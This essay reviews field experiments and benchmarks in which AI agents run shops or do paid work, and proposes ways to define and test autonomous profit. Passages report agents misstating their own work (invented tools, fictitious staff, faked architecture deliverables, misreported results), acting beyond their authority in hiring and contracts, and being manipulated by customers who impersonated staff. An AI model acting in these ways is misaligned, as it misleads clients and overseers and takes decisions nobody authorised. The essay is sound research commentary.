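# What field experiments imply about when AI agents can run businesses and earn money unsupervised

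## What counts as an autonomous economic agent

An autonomous economic agent is an AI system that earns money with little or no human direction, whether by running a business, trading or raising funds. Software has traded shares for decades, but only within rules that people wrote for that one job. General-purpose language models made a broader kind of agent possible. Since 2025 researchers have given such agents bank accounts, shops and websites. Company founders and forecasters have used these trials to predict when AI will run businesses alone. Their predictions differ a good deal, partly because they mean different things by "run", "alone" and "earn".

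### Agents and scaffolding

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as email, a browser or a bank account. A language model alone only produces text, so a developer connects it to a program that runs in a loop. The program sends the model its goal, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes out the next action, such as an order to a supplier. The program carries it out, adds the outcome to the record and sends everything back for the next step. Running a business may take thousands of these steps, and an early mistake stays in the record, where later steps can build on it. In early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still listed recovery from basic errors in longer workflows as difficult for AI systems.

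Scaffolding is the software, tools, memory and procedures around a model, along with any other agents that supervise it. In 2025, for example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, worked with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, to let an agent run a small automated store in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, and its scaffolding gave it web search, an email tool, a channel for chatting with customers, control over checkout prices, and a place to keep notes. It needed the notes because the shop's full history would not have fit in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once.

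Later scaffolding is more elaborate. Andon Labs now runs its shops and cafés with a lead agent as chief executive and agents under it that handle procurement, customer messages and logistics, according to *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, Fortune, 2026).

Every trial tests a model and its scaffolding together. Anthropic's staff thought that more careful prompts and easier-to-use business tools would fix many of their AI shopkeeper's mistakes, even without a better model. If they are right, a forecaster who compares two trials a year apart can't credit the whole difference to better models.

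### Simulations and field experiments

Andon Labs started with a simulation. In the current version, *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent manages a vending machine for a simulated year. It starts with $500 and owes $2 a day for the site. If it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row, it is bankrupt and the run ends early. The agent emails simulated suppliers, some of whom quote absurd prices or try a bait-and-switch. Simulated customers buy more or less depending on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Andon Labs scores each model by its bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

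A simulation is easy to repeat, puts every model in the same situation and compresses a year into a manageable run. But an agent can do well by exploiting the designers' assumptions about the world. *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*, a Decoder news article about a rival simulation, reports its researchers' objection that the supplier in Vending-Bench is another AI, which can reward an agent for promises no real business would believe. The rival simulation uses fixed rules instead, which closes that loophole but limits the variety of situations the agent can face.

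A field experiment is a trial in the real world, with real customers, counterparties or money. Experimenters don't have to simulate customers, because real ones can ignore the agent, haggle or ask for a refund. But the trials are short and hard to repeat. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes a 24-hour run. No one can rerun the same day with the same strangers and a different model, so luck is difficult to separate from skill.

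Some field experiments are also partly simulated. In the Anthropic shop, the goods and payments were real, but the email tool could not send mail to the outside world. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without making this apparent to the agent, and nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees, who enjoyed trying to make it misbehave. The experiment could therefore test how an agent copes with persistent customers, but not how it would fare with a wholesaler who had no interest in the experiment. For any trial, it helps to check which counterparties (supplier, customer, bank, landlord, regulator) the experimenters supplied.

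A few groups run the main experiments. Anthropic and Andon Labs began with the office shop, and Andon Labs has since moved on to a retail store, a café and, in December 2026, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which agents think up their own businesses and compete for real profit. AI Digest, a project that explains AI to the public, runs the AI Village, where several agents, each with its own computer, pursue goals such as raising money for charity while an audience watches. Bottleneck Labs gives an agent a computer, a bank account and an instruction to make money or grow a business, then reports what the agent did.

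### Three milestones

Forecasts about AI in business tend to run together three milestones that could arrive years apart.

The least autonomous arrangement is a supervised business, which an agent runs while humans approve or correct its decisions. Supervision can range from a human approval step (a point at which a person must confirm an action before it takes effect) for every purchase to a weekly review of the accounts. Either way, a person catches some of the errors, so the results reflect the work of both the agent and its supervisors.

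An AI agent runs an unsupervised profitable business only if no human makes, approves or corrects its decisions and revenue exceeds every cost of the operation. An agent can meet one condition without the other. It might run for months without help but lose money throughout, or make a good profit only because a person cancels its worst orders.

Income is agent-controlled when the agent earns the money and decides what happens to it, and no person can redirect it or take it back. This possibility interests safety researchers most. Anthropic's staff wrote that an AI that could make its own money with no person involved, and could also upgrade itself, would be "a striking new actor" in the economy and in politics. An agent could have this practical control whether or not the law recognised it as an owner.

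An agent could control an income before it has ever run a profitable business, for example if it had sole access to a cryptocurrency wallet funded by donations. The reverse is probably more common, where an agent runs a very profitable business unsupervised but the owner collects the money.

Most of the confusion is about where to draw the line between supervised and unsupervised. Lichtenberg wrote that the office vending machine began from the premise of an agent running a business "with no human input". In the same article, Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, spoke more narrowly of zero human "decision-makers". The narrower phrase is the useful one, because people stock the shelves and make the coffee in Andon Labs' businesses. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the agents running its vending machines made all business decisions, and the company might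 help with ordering and physical tasks on request, for a fee. Someone who fills a fridge at the agent's request is supplying labour, just as a delivery firm would, and that work belongs in the accounts as a cost but doesn't count as supervision.

Andon Labs' San Francisco store is harder to classify. The agent hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs is their formal employer and guarantees their pay. The company has said that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", which seems to mean that a person can overrule the agent on pay and dismissal. The store is a supervised business for those decisions, even if the agent can choose stock and set prices freely.

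Every responsible experimenter keeps an off switch, so a definition that ruled out trials with one would rule out nearly every trial. A workable rule is to count a run as unsupervised if nobody uses the switch. If someone steps in to stop a bad decision, they have corrected the agent and the run no longer qualifies. The definition can allow human work before the start, such as opening the accounts or writing the instructions, provided the forecaster specifies this in the forecast.

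The milestone that matters depends on the reader's concern. A company that wants to cut its management costs may need only a supervised business. Anthropic's staff pointed out that firms could adopt an AI manager that isn't perfect, as long as it is competitive with human performance at a lower cost in some cases. Someone worried about AI systems gathering resources beyond anyone's reach should watch for agent-controlled income, which could appear even in a business too small for economists to notice.

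### Full-cost profit

Profit sounds like the easy part of the definition, but experimenters often report the change in an agent's bank balance, and the bank balance usually leaves out the largest expense. Full-cost profit is revenue minus all costs:

full-cost profit = revenue − (purchases and fees + inference + human help + refunds)

Inference cost is the cost of running the model. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word, for both the text a model reads and the text it writes. Because the loop sends the record back at every step, an agent reads far more than it writes, and a long-running agent reads a great deal.

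In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each had $300 and up to 72 hours to make money online. Their combined cash balance fell from $2,100 to $1,740.20, a loss of about $360. The lab also spent around $2,800 on inference, and the agents earned no revenue from customers. Including inference, the loss was about $3,160, roughly nine times the drop in the cash balance.

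The inference bill came from the 274 million tokens the agents read and the 7.2 million they wrote, or about 38 read for each one written. They made 27,053 tool calls, such as clicks, searches and messages, so inference cost roughly ten cents per call.

Spending averaged about $400 on inference and $51 on transactions per agent. If each agent had paid for its own inference out of its $300, and spent at a steady rate, it would have run out of money after about two of the three days. An agent that took $200 from customers would have shown a profit of about $149 on its bank statement, but a loss of about $251 once inference was included. Whether it counted as a success would therefore depend on whether its accounts included inference. Over a year, $400 every three days comes to nearly $49,000, which is comparable to a person's salary.

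The $3,160 figure is still too low because it leaves out the time Bottleneck Labs' staff spent building the software and monitoring the runs. Even one hour of staff time per agent per day, at an assumed $30 an hour, would have added $90 per agent, more than the average agent spent on transactions.

Andon Labs' scores need the same care. *Vending-Bench 2* ranks models by bank balance, which excludes the cost of running them, and shows that cost in a separate chart. A model writes 60 to 100 million tokens over the simulated year. At an illustrative price of $10 per million, this output alone would cost $600 to $1,000, more than the $500 the business starts with. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the technology site Paktechstan, reports that the published profit figures for *Make Me a Million-Bench* also exclude the cost of computing, and that Andon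 Labs did not release that cost.

The cash balance is still a fair way to compare two agents as shopkeepers, just as one might compare two managers by their takings before looking at their wages. But it is not enough to determine whether anyone would want to keep the business open.

Full-cost figures from research trials can also overstate costs. *Vending-Bench 2* uses list prices without caching, the discount that developers give when a model rereads text it has already processed, so a real operator might pay less. An operator could also hand routine steps to a cheaper model. Prices also change. If inference cost a tenth as much, the seven runs would have cost about $640 in total instead of $3,160, even with the same decisions by the agents. An agent can therefore move towards full-cost profit by earning more or by becoming cheaper to run, so profit forecasts depend partly on future computing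 prices.

### What a usable forecast must state

A forecast is usable if two people who disagree about AI would still agree, when the day comes, on whether it came true. For forecasts about AI-run businesses that takes six pieces of information:

- The milestone: a supervised business, an unsupervised profitable business, or agent-controlled income.
- The kind of business. An agent that sells documents online never needs anyone to lift a box, while a café needs baristas and has to satisfy city regulators.
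- The duration. One lucky sale can put a three-day trial in profit, and refunds, taxes and quiet months turn up later.
- The human help allowed, including who may set up the accounts, who does the physical work, and whether anyone may step in.
- The costs counted, with inference and human help named explicitly, since these are the two that experimenters most often leave out.
- The date by which it should happen.

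Petersson's forecast, which Lichtenberg reported in June 2026, shows how much can be missing. Asked how far AI is from running whole companies, Petersson said zero years for a vending machine business, perhaps two for something like Walmart and perhaps five for health care. That gives the kind of business and implies dates of mid-2028 for the supermarket and mid-2031 for the hospital, but leaves the rest open. If agents at a supermarket chain choose the stock and set the prices in June 2028, but managers approve large orders and nobody has published the inference bill, Petersson could fairly say the forecast was right and a sceptic could fairly disagree.

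A complete forecast for a more modest business might read: "By 31 December 2027, an AI agent will run an online shop for ninety consecutive days, and the shop's revenue will exceed all its costs, including inference, packing and refunds. Humans will open the accounts and pack the parcels but will not make, approve or correct any decision." The forecast would be much easier to fulfil if the period were three days or if the costs excluded inference.

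## Choosing an economic test: can an agent turn $100,000 into $1 million?

Two years before Anthropic opened its office shop, Mustafa Suleyman (2023), in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI. His test sets a clear numerical target, which most forecasts about AI and business lack, but a single success would prove much less than it seems to.

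### Suleyman's modern Turing test

In the original Turing test, which the computer scientist Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine passes if human judges can't tell it from a person in a typed conversation. Suleyman thought that language models were close to passing it, if they hadn't already, and that passing it revealed little about what they could achieve in the world. In the "modern Turing test", the machine runs a business instead of holding a conversation.

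To pass, the agent would have to research and design a product, deal with manufacturers and logistics hubs, negotiate contracts, and create and run marketing campaigns. Fortune (2023), describing the test before Suleyman's book *The Coming Wave* came out, also mentioned an e-commerce business plan. Suleyman considered hierarchical planning, which means breaking a large goal into smaller ones and combining the results, the main technical obstacle. The agent would also need a reliable memory and current information about things like components and shipping.

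In Suleyman's test, a person would still approve "various points", open the bank account and sign the contracts, so it tests a supervised business. How closely the business is supervised depends on which points the person approves. The book also predicted that an agent would later pass the test fully autonomously, according to a *Book review* on the forum LessWrong. Only that version would show that an agent can run an unsupervised business.

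Suleyman calls a system that could pass the test an "artificial capable intelligence", or ACI. It sits between the AI of 2023 and artificial general intelligence, a still-speculative system usually taken to match people across nearly all intellectual work. Suleyman cares about what an ACI can get done with minimal oversight, not whether it is intelligent "as such". Suleyman imagined it selling, hiring and planning for a company while a small team of managers checked its work. Since the same abilities could help someone win an election or hack a rival, Suleyman also wanted a public conversation, and probably a pause, before anyone put such a system into use. That somewhat complicates the test, because running it requires putting such a system into use.

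In January 2026 Suleyman restated the test as whether an agent can take $100,000 and "legally turn it into $1 million" (Agarwal, 2026, *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*). The new wording adds the requirement that the money be made legally and omits the retail platform and the deadline. In a conversation with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, quoted in Metatrends' *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously*, Suleyman described it simply as a tenfold return on investment.

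These may just be shorthand for the 2023 version, but taken literally they describe a much easier test. The original instruction requires the agent to sell something, whereas a tenfold return can come from a lottery ticket. With no deadline, the agent could also just hold an index fund, which at 7% a year turns $100,000 into $1 million in about 34 years.

Restating the test as turning $100,000 into $1 million makes clear that the agent must have $1 million at the end. To "make $1 million" on a retail platform could also mean $1 million in sales, which an agent could reach by buying $100,000 of stock and reselling it at cost ten times over.

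### How often a gambler would pass

Suppose an agent ignores commerce and gambles. In a fair gamble, such as an even-money bet on a coin toss, the player neither gains nor loses on average. The agent keeps betting until it has either $1 million or nothing. If p is its chance of reaching $1 million, its average final balance is p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0. Fair bets leave the average where it started, so:

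p × $1,000,000 = $100,000, and p = 1/10

An agent could turn $100,000 into $1 million by staking everything on three coin tosses in a row. It has a one in eight chance of winning all three, which would leave it with $800,000. If it then bets only what it needs to reach $1 million, it will succeed eight times in ten, so its overall chance is one in ten.

No sequence of fair bets gives an agent better than a 1 in 10 chance of turning $100,000 into $1 million. A thousand agents that start with $100,000 each will finish, on average, with the same $100 million in total, which is enough for only 100 millionaires. If some agents stop early with money left over, there is less for the winners. Casino margins and trading fees lower the odds further. Only an agent that can run up debts could beat 1 in 10, because other people would bear some of its losses.

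Now let 20 agents gamble independently. Each one fails with probability 0.9, so all 20 fail with probability 0.9^20, or about 0.12. The chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

With seven agents, the number in Bottleneck Labs' trial, the odds that at least one would pass are already slightly better than even. On average, two of the 20 agents would pass, and their combined $2 million would equal what all 20 started with. But if only the winners' owners publish their results, the public will hear that an AI has made a million dollars.

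How much a reported success should change a forecast depends on how many agents tried and which results were reported. A skilled agent that would pass half the time is five times as likely to succeed as the gambler, who passes 10% of the time. If the experimenters announce a single attempt in advance and it succeeds, that is therefore decent evidence of skill. If 20 agents try and forecasters learn only that at least one passed, that outcome is almost certain with skilled agents and 88% likely with gamblers. It is only about 1.14 times as likely with skilled agents, so it should barely change the forecast.

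Publishing the number of attempts mostly solves this problem. If 20 independent gamblers took the test, five or more would pass only about 4% of the time, so five passes would be hard to attribute to luck. But AI agents may not be independent. Twenty copies of one model might well buy the same cryptocurrency in the same week, and a dozen passes could then result from one lucky bet. The experimenters therefore also have to check how the agents made their money.

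Diamandis thinks an agent has already shown that the tenfold gain is possible. By his account, the researcher Andy Ayrey released an agent called Truth Terminal in mid-2024 to debate and spread ideas on the social network X. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin. The agent began promoting a meme coin, a cryptocurrency that people trade for its popularity rather than for any product behind it. The coin's market value rose above $800 million, and the agent's wallet grew from $50,000 to over $1 million.

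That is a twentyfold gain, and attracting attention is a commercial skill. But Truth Terminal had no product, supplier or paying customers, so it would have failed the 2023 test. The $1 million was also the market value of a wallet, and selling a large holding of a fashionable coin would probably push its price down. Diamandis, whose newsletter also advertises a paid summit, doesn't say how many other agents and coins failed, so this is one success out of an unknown number of attempts.

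### The objection that most people would fail

Hackaday (2023), a technology site, objected that by Suleyman's measure most people aren't intelligent either. This seems a fair complaint about the name "Turing test", but it doesn't weaken the test itself. Suleyman had set aside the question of intelligence, and an agent that could do something most people can't would matter even more.

The objection is more damaging when an agent fails. There seem to be no published figures on how many people could turn $100,000 into $1 million in a few months, but it must be very few. If only one competent shopkeeper in a hundred could do it, an agent's failure is very weak evidence that it isn't a competent shopkeeper. An agent that reliably turned $100,000 into $130,000 in six months would also fail, though many investors would want to own it. The pass mark is too high for the test to show when agents become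 useful managers.

A tenfold return also depends on few others using the same strategy. If anyone can rent an agent that finds underpriced products, thousands of people will, and competition will drive returns down towards ordinary levels. Because the test partly measures an agent's lead over its rivals, a later agent could fail it despite being more capable than the first one to pass.

Comparing the agents with a group of experienced human sellers who have the same starting capital, deadline and rules would solve both problems. If the agents end up with more money than the people in the same market over the same months, the result is informative even if nobody gets near $1 million.

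### Smaller stakes and revenue targets

Other designs change the stake, the target or what the experimenters count. The same gambling calculation applies to all of them. An agent that starts with A dollars and needs B dollars has at most an A-in-B chance of reaching B through fair bets.

| Test | What it measures | Best odds for a fair gambler | Another way to pass without business skill |
|---|---|---|---|
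| $100,000 to $1 million | Very fast growth | 1 in 10 | Hold an asset that becomes fashionable |
| Any profit on a $300 stake | Whether income exceeds spending | Over 99 in 100 | Sell to people who follow the experiment |
| $100 to $10,000 in 60 days | Very fast growth from almost nothing | 1 in 100 | Sell at a loss, if only revenue counts |
| Pay for freelance jobs | Quality of finished work | None | Hide the defects from the client |

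The second row is correct because an agent that only needs to finish a dollar up can risk its whole $300 to win that dollar, and it will succeed about 300 times for every failure. Checking whether an agent made a profit is therefore nearly useless as a test unless the experimenters also look at the size of the profit and how the agent made it.

A fixed stake also rewards doing nothing. The seven agents in Bottleneck Labs' trial finished with an average of about $249 of their $300, so an agent that ignored its instructions and left the money alone would have beaten the average. Any ranking by final balance, including that of *Make Me a Million-Bench*, should include the score of an agent that does nothing. The main advantage of a small stake is that experimenters can afford many runs, although inference can easily cost more than the stake.

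Some agents could reach the target of $10,000 from $100 in 60 days by gambling, although the hundredfold gain makes it sound much harder than Suleyman's. The money for one of Suleyman's attempts would fund a thousand of these, and a thousand gamblers would produce about ten winners. The target is also easy to game if it is based on revenue. An agent could charge each customer $100 and pay a supplier $101 to ship the product. After a hundred sales, it would have $10,000 in revenue and have lost its entire $100.

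The deadline usefully rules out patient investing, but it also gives the agent a bad incentive. Under the test's scoring, an agent that is far behind on day 50 loses nothing by making a wild bet or running a dishonest advertisement, and customers may not ask for refunds until day 70. Anyone who sets a short deadline needs to check the agent's conduct and keep the books open after the deadline passes.

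### Paid freelance work

One lucky break matters much less in a long series of small jobs. The most direct test of this kind is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI. It contains 240 real projects from freelancers on the website Upwork, in fields such as architecture, video, audio, product design and data analysis. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a professional 11.5 hours and paid $200. The whole set was worth $143,991, an average of about $600 a project.

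The agent gets the client's brief and files and produces the work. For each project, three human evaluators compare the agent's work with what the professional delivered and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that the agent passes, with no partial credit.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Many of the failures were amateurish work, truncated videos or files that wouldn't open. In mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best result rose from 6 projects to 38 in under eight months. Those are the latest published scores, but stronger models have come out since, so the best current agent would probably do better.

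Some of the rise comes from scaffolding and larger computing budgets. The first agents had at most $30 of computing per project. By mid-2026 the limit was $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5, and each agent could work for up to 24 hours on a computer with over 30 professional applications. The Center for AI Safety also added a second agent to criticise each draft as a demanding client would, because the working agents tended to overrate their own output.

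Suppose Fable 5 attempted every project, and the projects it passed paid the average $600. It would earn about $95 per attempt (15.8% of $600) but could spend up to $150 on inference, so it would lose money if inference cost more than $95 on average. On the same assumptions, Opus 4.8 would earn about $50 per attempt and could spend at most $50, so it would roughly break even at worst, despite passing half as many projects. Either agent could do better by bidding only for work it does well, if it could tell which work that was. Project length would be a poor guide, because the agents' success rate did not fall on projects that took professionals longer.

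The index leaves out projects that need direct contact with clients, so an agent never has to find a client, win the job, agree on a price or argue about a late change. It also leaves out physical work and anything that takes months to evaluate, such as improving a website's search ranking. A high automation rate would show that an agent can make things people pay for, which a business needs, but an agent could score well without any business skill.

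Clients can also miss faked work. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed, but an evaluator has to open the 3D model to notice. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge in place of people, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. The judge ranked the AI models in about the right order, so an AI judge can be used to compare agents but not to determine whether a customer would pay for their work.

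Other tests of paid work produce much higher numbers, mostly because they measure something easier. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two other tests of professional tasks, OpenAI's GDPval and APEX-Agents. They expected progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness, but found the tasks too neatly defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

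Public tasks also become less useful as tests over time. Mercor, a company that publishes AI benchmarks, compared models' scores on the original GDPval and on its own extended version. Claude Opus 5 fell from 85.6% to 62.9% and Fable 5 from 78.6% to 65.3%, which put Fable 5 ahead. The new tasks may just be harder, but the change in ranking suggests that some models had become better suited to the old questions than to the work in general.

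In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI models on work from their own employer, the research group Epoch AI. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that an employee would have to meet. The researchers still counted these tasks as failures because a manager would have rejected or revised every one. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented this as a finding about the models it was testing. An agent running a shop could similarly mistake a broken checkout page for a lack of demand. A follow-up with newer models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), again found that none of the six met the employee standard. However, Epoch AI had already dropped one task from its tests, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually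 got it right the first time, and the group now partly automates that step.

### Specification of a good test

A good test has real customers, like Suleyman's, and many strictly graded attempts, like the freelance index. The figures below are illustrative. The stakes total $200,000, twice the cost of one attempt at Suleyman's test.

- **Attempts:** Twenty agents start with $5,000 each. The experimenters announce all 20 in advance and publish every result, including the median and the combined profit, next to the $5,000 that an idle agent would keep.
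- **Duration:** The agents trade for 180 days, and the books stay open for another 60 to catch refunds and unpaid bills.
- **Legality and source of income:** An outside reviewer checks contracts, advertising and tax. Only sales to customers with no connection to the experiment count, so gambling wins and rising asset prices do not.
- **Costs:** The result is full-cost profit, with inference at the price actually paid and human labour at a market wage.
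- **Human help:** The experimenters log every intervention with its time and reason. If anyone approves or corrects a business decision, that run counts as supervised.
- **Human comparison:** Twenty experienced online sellers get the same stake, period and rules, and their own working hours count as a cost.

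## Judging improvement in shops run by AI

The evidence comes from a handful of single shops, each with its own model, tools, customers and amount of human help. No one has yet compared a large group of AI shopkeepers with a similar group of human ones. Agents running on newer models were noticeably better at finding and pricing goods. No shop has shown a profit after all costs are counted, and the newest ones still lose money, partly because Andon Labs gave their agents a much harder job.

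### The office shop in spring 2025

Anthropic's first shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which the staff nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs' employees filled the shelves. Anthropic told the agent that it could sell more than snacks and drinks, which led to much of the shop's trouble.

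Claudius did parts of the job well. When someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers. It turned a customer's suggestion into a pre-order service, and it refused requests for harmful substances.

The shop still lost money. Anthropic charted its falling net value without giving a total, and traced the steepest drop to metal cubes. One employee had jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others then wanted one too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, bought many of them and sold them for less than it had paid.

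It also missed easy profits. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It raised a price in response to demand just once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. It kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge next to the shop had the same drink for free. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

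The discounts are the most informative failure because Claudius repeated the mistake after someone explained it, which suggests it could keep losing money on the same error. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, and an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

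On 31 March 2025, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. It recovered after inventing a meeting in which Anthropic's security team gave it an explanation for its confusion. Anthropic never worked out what caused the episode.

Anthropic concluded it would not hire Claudius, but thought better search tools and software for tracking customers would probably help. It blamed the discounts on the model's training as a helpful assistant, which made the model too willing to grant requests. It thought developers might eventually train models specifically to make sound business decisions.

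### Seven machines by August 2025

Andon Labs then expanded, and by late August 2025 it had installed seven agent-run vending machines at AI companies and similar firms, according to its *Safety Report* (2025). The agents had used six language models and served more than 500 people. Total sales came to just over $14,000, or about $2,000 a machine and $28 a customer.

None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly stepped in. The staff reminded agents of their profit goal, which helped, and a person checked every final purchase. That check stopped a scheme in which customers copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. A reviewer also blocked an email to MIT in which an agent tried to license algorithms for a customer who pretended to have $1 million. The agents would presumably have done worse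 without this help, so the August result overstates how well they would manage shops unsupervised.

The customers biased it in the opposite direction. As in Anthropic's shop, they enjoyed tricking the agents, and most machines faced several attempts a day. In one office, Claude Sonnet 4 announced a happy hour at which everything cost $1, agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck at that price, and gave away $49,000 of store credit in a related deal. Andon Labs reasonably accepted the loss of realism because it wanted the safety testing, but the August figures are therefore a poor estimate of how the same agents would do in an ordinary office, where fewer customers would try to trick them.

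Some agents also gave false accounts of their own work. GPT-5 told an Andon Labs employee that it had a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts, which didn't exist, and made up the tool's name and technical details when questioned. A smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, invented a pricing team of four named people. So a supervisor can't rely on asking the agent how the business works.

The August account overlaps with the second phase of Anthropic's experiment. The agent that wrote to MIT signed on behalf of "Vendings and Stuff", the name Claudius had chosen for its business at Anthropic. A forecaster who treated the August machines and phase two as independent trials would count some evidence twice.

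### Phase two of the office shop

For phase two, Anthropic upgraded the shopkeeper to Claude Sonnet 4 and later to Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) charts profits across all the locations, and weeks with a negative margin largely disappear as the phase goes on. The agent had become much better at serving customers who just wanted to buy something. It reliably found goods, set prices that left a margin and completed the sales, and it even made money on some of the tungsten cubes.

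A positive margin does not necessarily mean that the shop made a profit after all its costs. Anthropic did not report the cost of inference or put a value on the human help. It also became much easier to make a profit on cubes after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and engraved them itself, so the shop's profit depends on whether its accounts include the machine.

Phase two was also still supervised. Anthropic gave the agents no means of payment so that a person would check every purchase, and its staff had to keep the agents out of bad deals. In one case, an engineer proposed that the shop agree on January's onion price in advance, and the agents were ready to sign until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. In another, after someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum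 wage. Claudius also had no authority to hire anyone.

The agents remained easy to fool. During a vote to name a new agent, one employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius believed it, confused naming the agent with choosing a chief executive, and announced that a staff member named Mihir now ran the company. Anthropic concluded that a wide gap remained between "capable" and "completely robust".

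### What else changed in phase two

It would be tempting to credit the better results to the better models, but Anthropic rebuilt much of the shop at the same time.

Anthropic considered new procedures among the most effective changes. In phase one, Claudius would answer a request with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In phase two, its instructions required it to research both before answering. Prices rose and waits grew longer, but the quotes were realistic. The research depended on improved tools, including a web browser for comparing suppliers and checking delivery terms. Anthropic thought these tools had also helped a lot.

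The inventory system now always displayed what Claudius had paid for each item. Anthropic added this to make sales at a loss less likely. It addresses the losses on the cubes, because an agent that can see the cost next to the price doesn't need to remember it. Claudius could also create payment links and collect the money before it ordered anything, which protected it from customers who never paid. A customer relationship management system, which sales departments use to track customers and orders, gave Claudius some of the memory it had lacked. Anthropic had expected such a system to help but did not report its effect separately.

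Anthropic appointed an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to set targets and restrain Claudius, but it was a disappointment. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up all the revenue from a sale. It turned down over a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. In one message it set a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter, reported $2,649.20 so far, and got the remaining gap wrong by about $64. On some nights the two agents chatted until morning about "eternal transcendence", which added inference costs without producing any sales.

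Anthropic suspected that the shop had started to make money despite its chief executive, Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. This counts against the expectation that AI supervisors will soon replace human ones, because a second copy of an easily deceived model will often be fooled by the same false claims.

A separate agent for custom merchandise worked better. Clothius designed T-shirts, hats and a popular stress ball, many of which sold at a decent profit, while Claudius concentrated on food and drink. Anthropic partly credited the clear division of work. Some of the improvement may also have come from selling products with higher margins.

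The shop also expanded, adding a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. Anthropic opened the new locations because staff there felt left out, and did not claim that they made the business more efficient. The new machines brought in new customers, which makes the combined profit chart harder to compare with the original fridge's.

Finally, the customers' behavior changed. Better prompts reduced the unwise discounts, but Anthropic's employees had also grown tired of asking for them. An unchanged agent would have earned more in month eight than in month one for that reason alone, because fewer people were trying to take advantage of it.

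### Separating the model from the scaffolding

A forecaster needs to know how much each cause contributed, because they improve at different speeds. If newer models caused most of the improvement, the next generation should bring another gain without any effort by the shop. If the improvement came from procedures and a visible cost column, a business can get that one-time gain today with an old model.

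Suppose that the old shop lost $100 a week and the new one made $50. These are invented figures. Anthropic ran only two of the four combinations needed to explain the $150 improvement:

| | Old scaffolding | New scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | −$100 | Not tried |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not tried | +$50 |

If Sonnet 3.7 with the new scaffolding made $20 a week, the scaffolding alone would have added $120. If Sonnet 4.5 with the old scaffolding lost $70, the model alone would have added $30, and the two effects would total $150. But both missing results could instead be −$100. In that case, neither change would help without the other, perhaps because the old model did not use the new tools and the new model needed them. The improvement could not then be divided between the model and the scaffolding.

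With four machines, Anthropic could have run all four combinations at once and swapped them between machines every few weeks in a random order. Each combination would then have faced the same offices and the same mix of bored and mischievous customers. The experimenters would have needed to count the stock at every swap, so that they didn't blame an agent for unsold cubes its predecessor had bought, and to apply the same rules for human help throughout. A simulation such as *Vending-Bench 2* would cost less, but it can't show how real colleagues would treat each model.

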